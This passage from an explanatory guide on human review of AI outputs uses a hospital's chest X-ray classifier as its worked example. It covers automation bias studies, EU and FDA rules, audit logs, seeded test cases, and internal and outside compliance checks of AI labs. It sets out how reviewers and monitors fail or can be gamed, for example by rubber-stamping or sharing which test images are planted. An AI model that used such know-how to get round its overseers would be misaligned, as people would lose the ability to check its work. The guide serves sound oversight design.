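The last entry shows a gap in the approval. The chief medical officer allowed any radiologist on duty to switch the flags off, which doesn't help when no radiologist is there. Giving the senior radiographer the same power changes the approval, so the chief medical officer has to sign the change.

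### How many errors get through

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers notice and correct. Suppose the department takes 10,000 films, of which 200 show a collapsed lung, and the classifier flags 188 of these and misses 12. If radiologists catch 70% of the 12, the classifier and the radiologists both miss 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 collapsed lungs. With a catch rate of 40%, they both miss 12 × 0.60 = 7.2, twice as many with the same classifier and the same rule.

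Radiologists can also overrule the classifier when it is right. If *c* is the catch rate and *d* is the share of correct flags that radiologists dismiss, total missed cases are 12 × (1 − *c*) + 188 × *d*. Dismissing 1% of the correct flags adds about 1.9 missed cases, so the total is 5.5 with a catch rate of 70% and 9.1 with a catch rate of 40%.

The hospital should compare these totals with its results before it had the classifier. If radiologists working alone missed 5% of collapsed lungs, they missed 10 of the 200. The classifier and the radiologists together would miss more than 10 if the catch rate fell below about 32%. Flagged patients would still get a faster reading, but more patients would go home with an undetected collapsed lung.

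### Why a catch rate measured without the system does not carry over

The hospital's radiologists may find 95% of collapsed lungs overall, but they would probably catch a smaller share of the 12 that the classifier misses, because those images are probably harder than average. A very small collapse, or one that looks like a fold of skin, can mislead a person as well as a classifier. The lab would get a better estimate of that share by mixing such images into an ordinary pile and asking radiologists to read them without the classifier. Suppose they find the collapse in 70% of these harder images.

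That figure could still be too high once the flags are on. Without flags, one image in 50 showed a collapsed lung. With a specificity of 95%, the classifier leaves 9,322 images unflagged, and only 12 of these, or one in 777, show a collapsed lung. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. The radiologist also knows that the classifier did not flag these images, and may search them less carefully.

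Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how wrong advice affects people who would otherwise have been right. Forty-six physicians first answered questions about skin conditions on their own, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise theirs. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in only 31 of them (64.6%).

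The physicians abandoned their own answer more often when a source seemed to support the model's. They kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 otherwise. This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, because the physicians rated the citations themselves, and some may have rated one as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. All of them had recorded an answer before seeing the model's, so a clause requiring reviewers to do the same will show when they change their answer but may not stop them from changing it.

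Clinicians' unaided skill can also decline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring the catch rate with the flags on.

### The annotation experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, and had deliberately paired four of those with a wrong figure.

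Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Overall accuracy is a poor guide where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction, as it would in the emergency department. The X-ray clause therefore makes it as easy to disagree with the classifier as to agree.

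The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. A lab that tests its reviewers mainly with obvious errors will overestimate how many errors they catch.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but it was only £0.75. Reading times were a poor sign of care, because participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly.

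Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of automation bias. They report that people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI, but they leave out the effect on accuracy. The finding about attitudes is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had completed an earlier survey. Every participant saw the supposed AI's figures, so there was no group working alone for comparison, and the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes those figures caused.

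### Trials with clinicians

Doctors can follow wrong advice even in their own specialty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

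Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

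Both studies compared wrong advice with right advice, so the gap includes both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. Neither study shows how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

A warning about the specific case may help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three other language models. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the suggestions (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

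The trial can't separate the effects of the reminder and the traffic light. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than errors that all models tend to make. Still, the result is better than those of earlier experiments with general warnings, probably because the traffic light showed physicians which answers to doubt.

### When people do better with AI

People prone to automation bias may still be better off with the system than without it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no control group that took a second look without the model's answers, so the second look itself might have produced some of the improvement.

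*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) also found a benefit in a randomised trial. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI, and the AI improved their diagnoses more often than it harmed them. Accuracy fell in 32 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations, but a review clause depends on how often the AI misleads pathologists when it is wrong. It was wrong in 120 observations, so that rate was about a tenth.

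AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

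Results may differ between studies partly because of who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the result. The mammogram study shows that expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

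Whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own opinion may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

That fits a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Review is therefore most promising where the reviewer has something the system lacks. The X-ray clause gives the radiologist earlier images and the reason for the request, neither of which the classifier sees.

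Extra research doesn't always provide that advantage. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a language model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

### Every output, a sample or the uncertain cases

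Reviewing everything can be dull work that people do badly, even though it sounds safest. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of experts to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases. These findings are the participants' impressions, because the workshops were meant to collect ideas for better software, not to measure how many errors each approach caught.

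Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 films go unflagged with scores just below the threshold, and that 8 of the 12 misses are among them.

| Who or what gets a review | Films read | Misses left at a 40% catch rate | Misses left at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every film | 10,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Unflagged films near the threshold | 800 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

Reviewing a random sample of cases helps the lab estimate how often the system fails, and it can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. It does almost nothing for patients whose cases are not sampled, so it suits low-stakes work, such as tagging old documents, where the lab can correct a whole batch later.

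Reviewing only the uncertain cases can catch more errors than reviewing everything if it makes people more careful. Careful reading of 800 films leaves 6.4 misses, compared with 7.2 after careless reading of all 10,000. But even a perfect reviewer of the uncertain films would not catch the four misses that the classifier confidently scored as normal. The classifier's scores can also shift in a new setting, as they did at Stanford, and a range of "uncertain" scores chosen on the old data may then exclude many of the cases it was meant to include.

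The hospital's scope statement requires every image to be read at least once. The hospital could add a second reading for images with scores near the threshold, but that would be a new use of the scores, so it would need its own approval.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deploying organisation to carry out.

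The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Deploying organisations have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

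The X-ray clause covers most of this list, but Article 14 doesn't require the lab to show that reviewers catch any particular share of errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with flawed advice. A lab could meet Article 14's wording with a good manual, a stop button and a training course even if its reviewers caught 40% of errors.

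A fixed minimum would be hard to write for systems as different as exam grading and border control. The requirement that oversight be effective gives regulators some basis to ask for evidence, though nobody knows yet how much they will ask for.

### The FDA's guidance on decision-support software

In the US, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The law excludes decision-support software from the definition if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation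 independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so no review clause can take it out of the device definition. The FDA might treat another tool from the same lab more leniently. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, which a professional then revises and finalises. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the rules apply.

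The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in validation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the individual patient. Too much detail can hinder review, so the most relevant information should come first.

The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and are more prone to automation bias under pressure. For example, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but it would be a regulated device if it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours.

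According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA discussed urgent decisions under the third criterion in its 2022 guidance and has since moved that discussion to the fourth. The move changed little in practice, and the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as urgent.

The FDA's criterion concerns what the software allows a clinician to do. The agency notes that some developers may need to test this with users, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch. People can have everything they need to check an output and still not check it properly. In the annotation experiment, the source table was on the same screen as the AI's figure, and participants accepted about 23% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category.

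### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. They follow bad advice, and they override good advice for poor reasons.

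In Green's view, such a policy gives a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person will supposedly correct it, without having to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output gets the blame, even though the agency and the vendor chose the system and set the working conditions.

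Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's claim about people's abilities may be too general, because the pathologists did better with AI and adopted few of its errors. But he could accept that result and still ask for similar evidence in each new setting, as he proposes. The disagreement is then mainly about who has to provide the evidence, and a lab that wants to rely on reviewers is in the best position to provide it.

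Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that bad oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They propose dividing oversight into several layers. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for drift and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. This answers part of the complaint about blame, because people other than the radiologist also have duties. The paper does not measure whether the layers reduce errors.

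Another reply is that removing the reviewer would leave the flawed system in place. Even if the reviewer catches only 40% of the classifier's 12 misses, review reduces them to 7.2. This is a good reason to keep review once a system is in use, but it doesn't address Green's main worry that the promise of review leads people to adopt a system they would otherwise refuse.

The hospital's approval has this weakness. The chief medical officer accepted the classifier's misses partly because a missed case "still reaches a radiologist within an hour". The safety case supports that claim with reading times, but it has no evidence that the radiologist will see the collapsed lung. The two weeks with hidden flags can't provide that evidence, because radiologists won't yet know which images the classifier didn't flag. If one of them overlooks an unflagged collapse in January, the file should show that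 the hospital approved the queue without knowing how often radiologists catch the classifier's misses, so that the radiologist doesn't take all the blame.

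## Checking that conditions are followed where the system is used

If the two weeks with hidden flags go well, the hospital's flags go live on 14 December. The hospital then has to check whether its radiologists follow the review clause, because a written rule is weak evidence that they do. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained invented material (AI "hallucinations") and other errors. According to Legal Cheek, the firm's guidance required lawyers to verify any AI-generated material rigorously. In its letter of apology, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm admits that its AI policies "were not followed". Mukunda (2026) points out in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a second review inside the firm also failed.

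The opposing law firm found the errors, and it had every reason to look for them. Most organisations have no such opponent, so they have to set up their own checks. A hospital, for example, usually has nobody rereading its X-rays to prove a radiologist wrong.

### Treating review as something to test

Drug companies have a similar problem with AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps using software tools. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for validating these agents in drug development, based on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts. It treats human review as a control that needs validation too. An organisation first rates the system's risk as if there were no controls, then works out how much review and other controls reduce it. This order partly answers Green's objection, because a promise of review can't lower the initial risk rating.

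The rating starts from the agent's autonomy, *A*, on a scale from 1 (looking up information) to 10 (changing its own behaviour over time). Three multipliers raise it if the agent's actions are hard to reverse, hard to understand or likely to affect patients:

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient)

The first two multipliers range from 1 to 1.5, and the third rises to 3 for direct patient care. Scores from 10 to 20 count as high risk and scores from 20 to 35 as very high. An agent that weighs up designs for a clinical trial scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4.

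The X-ray classifier isn't an agent, but the hospital can still use the formula. Applying a fixed threshold is level 4. Even with the lowest multipliers for reversibility and transparency, a patient multiplier of 3 makes the score 4 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 12, which rates as high. A separate rule raises any system with a patient multiplier of 3 to at least very high. The hospital couldn't get a lower starting rating on the grounds that a radiologist reads every image.

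The multipliers are illustrative and don't come from data. When Burugupalli and colleagues tried a narrower range of values, three of their four example systems fell by one category. Their requirement for effective oversight doesn't depend on these numbers. Oversight counts as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For example, a reviewer who sees only an agent's final recommendation may be unable to tell that the agent skipped an important source several steps earlier.

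*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that nobody knows whether a particular review step works until the team using it has tested it. The team should check whether the reviewer receives the required evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs a new approval. The test must not change the live system. In the hospital, for example, a planted X-ray must never end up in a real patient's record.

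### What a log can show

A useful log has a line for every output, whether or not anyone reviewed it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. For the X-ray queue, each line gives the image number, the release, the score, the arrival time, the radiologist's login, the times of opening and answering, and the answer. If the hospital built the log from the radiologists' answers instead, it would omit any image that nobody opened. The hospital also has to keep the images, because nobody can check a review without the original material. The transcription tool prevented such checks by erasing its audio.

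With this log, the hospital can check the one-hour deadline for every image and the limit of 20 images an hour for every shift. But the log can't show whether the radiologist looked carefully, or even who was looking, since a trainee may be working under a radiologist's login. The hospital should measure the hour up to when the radiologist answers, because a busy radiologist can open ten images at once and read them later.

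AI companies can keep similar records of the work their models produce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, and when they were found. The timing gives a rough upper limit on the share of defects that reviewers catch. If reviewers find 30 defects in a batch of code and another 20 are found after release, the reviewers caught at most 60%, since some defects may still be undiscovered. The paper rates the feasibility of this measure as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same output.

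### Review times and Cigna's denials

The time between a reviewer opening a case and answering it can show that the review was too short to be real. In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and procedures, and the doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. The list was not a learned system, but the sign-off raises the same question of whether anyone reviewed each case.

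One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even one minute per claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, but two months contain about 340 working hours. Any organisation can do this calculation from a count of reviews and a staff rota, even if nobody timed the reviews.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. When members sued that July, the company argued that its process was similar to those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive. Cigna already had data that would have revealed a problem, because it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases, but it apparently used the data to track output.

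A long review is weaker evidence of care than a very short one is of carelessness. A radiologist can leave an image open while she answers the phone, and she has a reason to do so if she knows the hospital times her reviews. Reading time was also a poor sign of care in the annotation experiment.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Suppose one system is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewers correct every error, while another is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers correct a tenth of the errors. Both have an override rate of 1%, but the second system's reviewers miss errors in 9% of cases.

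Polish job centres had a similar override rate. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 pieces of data, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but did so in just under one in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider the decisions carefully, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so the low rate can't have come mainly from confidence in the software.

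*How context matters* (2025), a study of frontline staff who oversee automated welfare decisions, notes that earlier research had focused on people's cognitive limitations. But a clerk may also notice an error and leave it alone out of fear of a supervisor, which training in automation bias wouldn't prevent.

For the X-ray queue, the hospital can work out in advance how often radiologists should disagree with the classifier. Out of 10,000 films, the classifier flags 188 that show a collapsed lung and 490 that don't, so careful radiologists should reject about 72% of the flags. If they reject only 40%, something is wrong with their reading or with the hospital's estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

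The override rate is much less useful for unflagged images. If radiologists catch 70% of the 12 collapsed lungs that the classifier misses, they disagree with it on about 498 of the 10,000 films. If they stop looking at unflagged images, they disagree on 490, a difference that could easily be chance. Setting a target for the override rate would make it even less informative, because reviewers can meet the target by changing a few harmless cases.

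### Sampling the records

Some breaches, such as a doctor sending a patient home before a radiologist has read the image, don't appear in the queue log. To find them, someone has to compare the log with the patient's notes, which takes too long to do for every patient.

Suppose the hospital's statistician draws 149 records at random and finds no breach. If 2% of all records contained a breach, the chance of drawing 149 clean ones would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. This is below 5%, so the statistician can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of all records contain a breach. With 148 records, the chance would be just over 5%.

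A rate just under 2% could still mean almost three breaches a day, because about 150 images arrive each day while the flags are active. If the statistician finds one breach among the 149 records, the upper limit rises to about 3.1%. A hospital that wants to allow for one breach and still support a rate below 2% needs 236 records, and it has to choose that number before starting.

Breaches may also be concentrated in a single shift. If 5% of the records come from Sunday evenings and 30% of those contain a breach, the overall rate is only 1.5%, and a random sample of 149 would have about a 10% chance of containing no breach. The hospital can draw a separate sample from the shifts it worries about. Staff who know which records the statistician will examine can correct them beforehand, so she should choose them herself, without notice, and use the times the software recorded.

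The result also depends on who examines the records. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

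The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it or consult the city's technology office. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the gap is still a good reason to have a second person re-examine some of the records the first person passed, without knowing the first result.

### Seeded cases

None of these checks measures whether reviewers notice errors, so the hospital also needs seeded cases, which have a known answer and appear in the normal workflow. Airports use them to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns the answer at once and then checks the bag again without the added image.

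In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threat images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find the real items, so the scores reflect skill. But screeners scored higher on projected images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find a smaller share of real ones.

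Seeded cases can also become less useful over time. The average score at the airport rose during the study, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the screeners had improved or because they had seen the same images before. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from weaker ones.

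The hospital needs seeded images that resemble the classifier's real misses. The two tests produced 24 such images (9 from the first and 15 from the second), and the hospital wants 60. With a miss rate of 6%, the lab has to run the classifier on about 600 more collapsed lungs to find the other 36. The lab could avoid this work by hiding the flags on images the classifier flagged, but those collapses are probably easier to see, so the catch rate would look too high.

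The statistician plants the 60 images over eight weeks, about one a day. Radiologists know that the hospital does this, but not when. Once a radiologist has answered, the software shows that the image was a test and removes it before a report can reach anyone's record. This requires changing the queue software, which then needs a new release and a new approval.

Suppose the radiologists notice 42 of the 60. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 57% to 80%. At rates in that range, they would miss between about 2 and 5 of the 12 collapsed lungs that the classifier misses in 10,000 films. If their catch rate were below about 32%, the hospital would miss more collapsed lungs than it did before it had the classifier. The chief medical officer had required the lower end of the interval to be at least 50%, to allow for seeded cases being easier to catch than real ones. Meeting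 that requirement takes at least 38 catches out of 60, so the radiologists pass.

The planted images may themselves make the radiologists more alert, because they raise the share of unflagged images that show a collapsed lung from one in 777 to about one in 113. The extra alertness may be good for patients, but the catch rate could fall again when the test ends, which is a reason to keep planting a few images. Radiologists can also game the test by telling one another which images are planted, or by recognising an old patient number.

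The result is weak evidence about any individual radiologist. If six radiologists each see ten of the images, the interval for the detection rate of one who catches seven runs from 40% to 89%. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 projected images per screener for a rough comparison, provided the images are hard enough. If a poor score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training, the recommended standard is stricter, and meeting it took an average of 214 images.

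### Interviews and complaints

Interviews can reveal why people break a rule. No log would show that staff in the Polish job centres feared their supervisors. At Cigna, a former doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 claims took ten seconds. But people may not notice their own habits, and they tend to give the official answer if their manager chose them for the interview or is in the room. Someone from outside the radiology department should choose whom to interview and keep their names confidential. Specific questions work better than general ones. It is harder to give a stock answer to "What did you do the last time there were 25 images in an hour?" than to "Do you follow the review clause?"

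Complaints can reveal harm that the reviewers missed, but so few people complain that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no harm occurred. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a denial from its batch process. Asser, writing for HealthLeaders, cites an appeal rate of 0.2% for all claims that US health insurers denied in 2021. One patient, a physician, went through an internal appeal and an outside review before Cigna paid for his $350 blood test. The outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

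An organisation can receive few complaints because it is hard to complain, even if nobody intended that. The New York auditors tested the city's hotline with calls about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had relied mainly on complaints to find them, so it would have seen little evidence even if violations were widespread.

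The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, citing limited resources. The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. City & State New York (2026) reported in August that a state audit found the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A tool that an agency doesn't report may escape every later check.

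In the hospital, patients don't know their place in the queue, so they can't complain about it. The hospital can instead search its records for patients in whom a doctor found a collapsed lung within two weeks of an X-ray that a radiologist had passed as normal. The search will include some lungs that collapsed after the X-ray and miss some patients who went to another hospital. Still, it comes close to Gaube and colleagues' test of effective oversight, which is whether the oversight makes harm less likely or less severe.

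### When a check fails

The first step is to find out whom the failure has already affected. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed all its filings in the case before it sent its apology, and found no other errors that it believed came from AI. If the X-ray log shows that a radiologist spent two seconds on each unflagged image last weekend, a colleague should reread those images the same day.

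Retraining is appropriate for a reviewer who does much worse than colleagues with the same workload. The EU, for example, requires extra training for airport screeners whose score on projected images falls below a set level. If everyone misses the same kind of error, the cause is more likely to be the working conditions or the task.

Reducing the load can mean fewer cases or shorter shifts. The EU lets baggage screeners look at X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. But there is little evidence for a limit of exactly 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. A radiologist's work also differs from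 a baggage screener's, so the hospital should compare its own results from quiet and busy hours.

Sometimes the reviewers are doing as well as anyone could, and the approver has to narrow the use or withdraw the system. Someone must be responsible for that decision. In Poland, clerks rarely overrode the software, but that was not enough to stop the profiling. The government decided to abolish it only after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the software could use.

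The hospital can settle its responses before the flags go live:

| Result | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist misses far more seeded cases than the others | Retrain, with a colleague rereading that radiologist's unflagged images until a new test | Head of radiology |
| Most misses occur when more than 15 images arrive in an hour | Lower the limit from 20 images an hour to 15 and call in a second radiologist sooner | Head of radiology |
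| Radiologists catch most misses on standing patients but few on bedside images | Switch the flags off for bedside images, as a new release | Chief medical officer |
| Radiologists catch fewer than 38 of the 60 seeded cases | Switch all flags off until they pass a new test | Chief medical officer |
| They fail again after retraining and with a lower load | Withdraw the classifier | Chief medical officer |

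Radiologists can practise on seeded images in the ordinary queue while the flags are off, but passing there wouldn't show how they read when flags are present. The new test has to display flags, so the hospital should run it on old images, away from the live queue. The test also needs 60 images that the radiologists haven't seen.

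## Checking that a lab follows its own release rules

Seeded cases test the radiologists, but the lab also made promises, such as to run the classifier for two weeks with its flags hidden before showing the first one on 14 December. The people who might break such a promise are also the best placed to notice if it is broken.

A compliance review examines whether an organisation did what its own policy or a law requires. It doesn't cover whether the policy was good enough, which an adequacy review examines. If the hospital had set its minimum sensitivity at 60% and properly tested the classifier against that, it would pass a compliance review.

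### Checks inside the organisation

Internal audit is the cheapest check. Someone from the hospital's quality department, who had no part in the project, can match each promise with evidence that carries a date:

| Promise | Evidence | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks with hidden flags come first | Queue log and the statistician's weekly counts | A visible flag before 14 December, or a week outside 67 to 123 |
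| A lawyer approves the use before the first flag | Date of the signature | A later date |
| Only the approved release runs | Fingerprints of the installed files | A mismatch without a new approval |
| The file lists every test run | The test script's own log | A run in the log that the file leaves out |

Suppose the lawyer signed on 16 December, two days after the first flag, and that the opinion was favourable and no patient was harmed. The hospital still used the software for two days without knowing whether it was allowed to. An auditor who checked only that the file contained an opinion would have missed this.

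An internal auditor can see everything, but her findings go to managers who may prefer to keep them quiet. Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to review regularly how it carries out the policy, but it sets no schedule and doesn't promise to publish the results.

Employees often know about a skipped test long before an auditor does. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. This choice matters because the officer also approves releases and interprets the policy. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

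The company promises to investigate reports promptly and protect the people who make them from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that this channel covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct comes under policies that Anthropic had not published. Outside research partners and evaluators can apparently use the channel too. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which helps when a rule is vague.

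Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but the change also leaves fewer people able to notice a false statement in the full version and report it.

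A board can question the chief executive and demand documents, but it usually depends on executives to tell it what to ask about. Anthropic's board, for example, learns of suspected breaches through the company's own updates. Auditors who report directly to the board would give it a second source of information.

### What an outside reviewer would do

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, May 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by then, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such a review.

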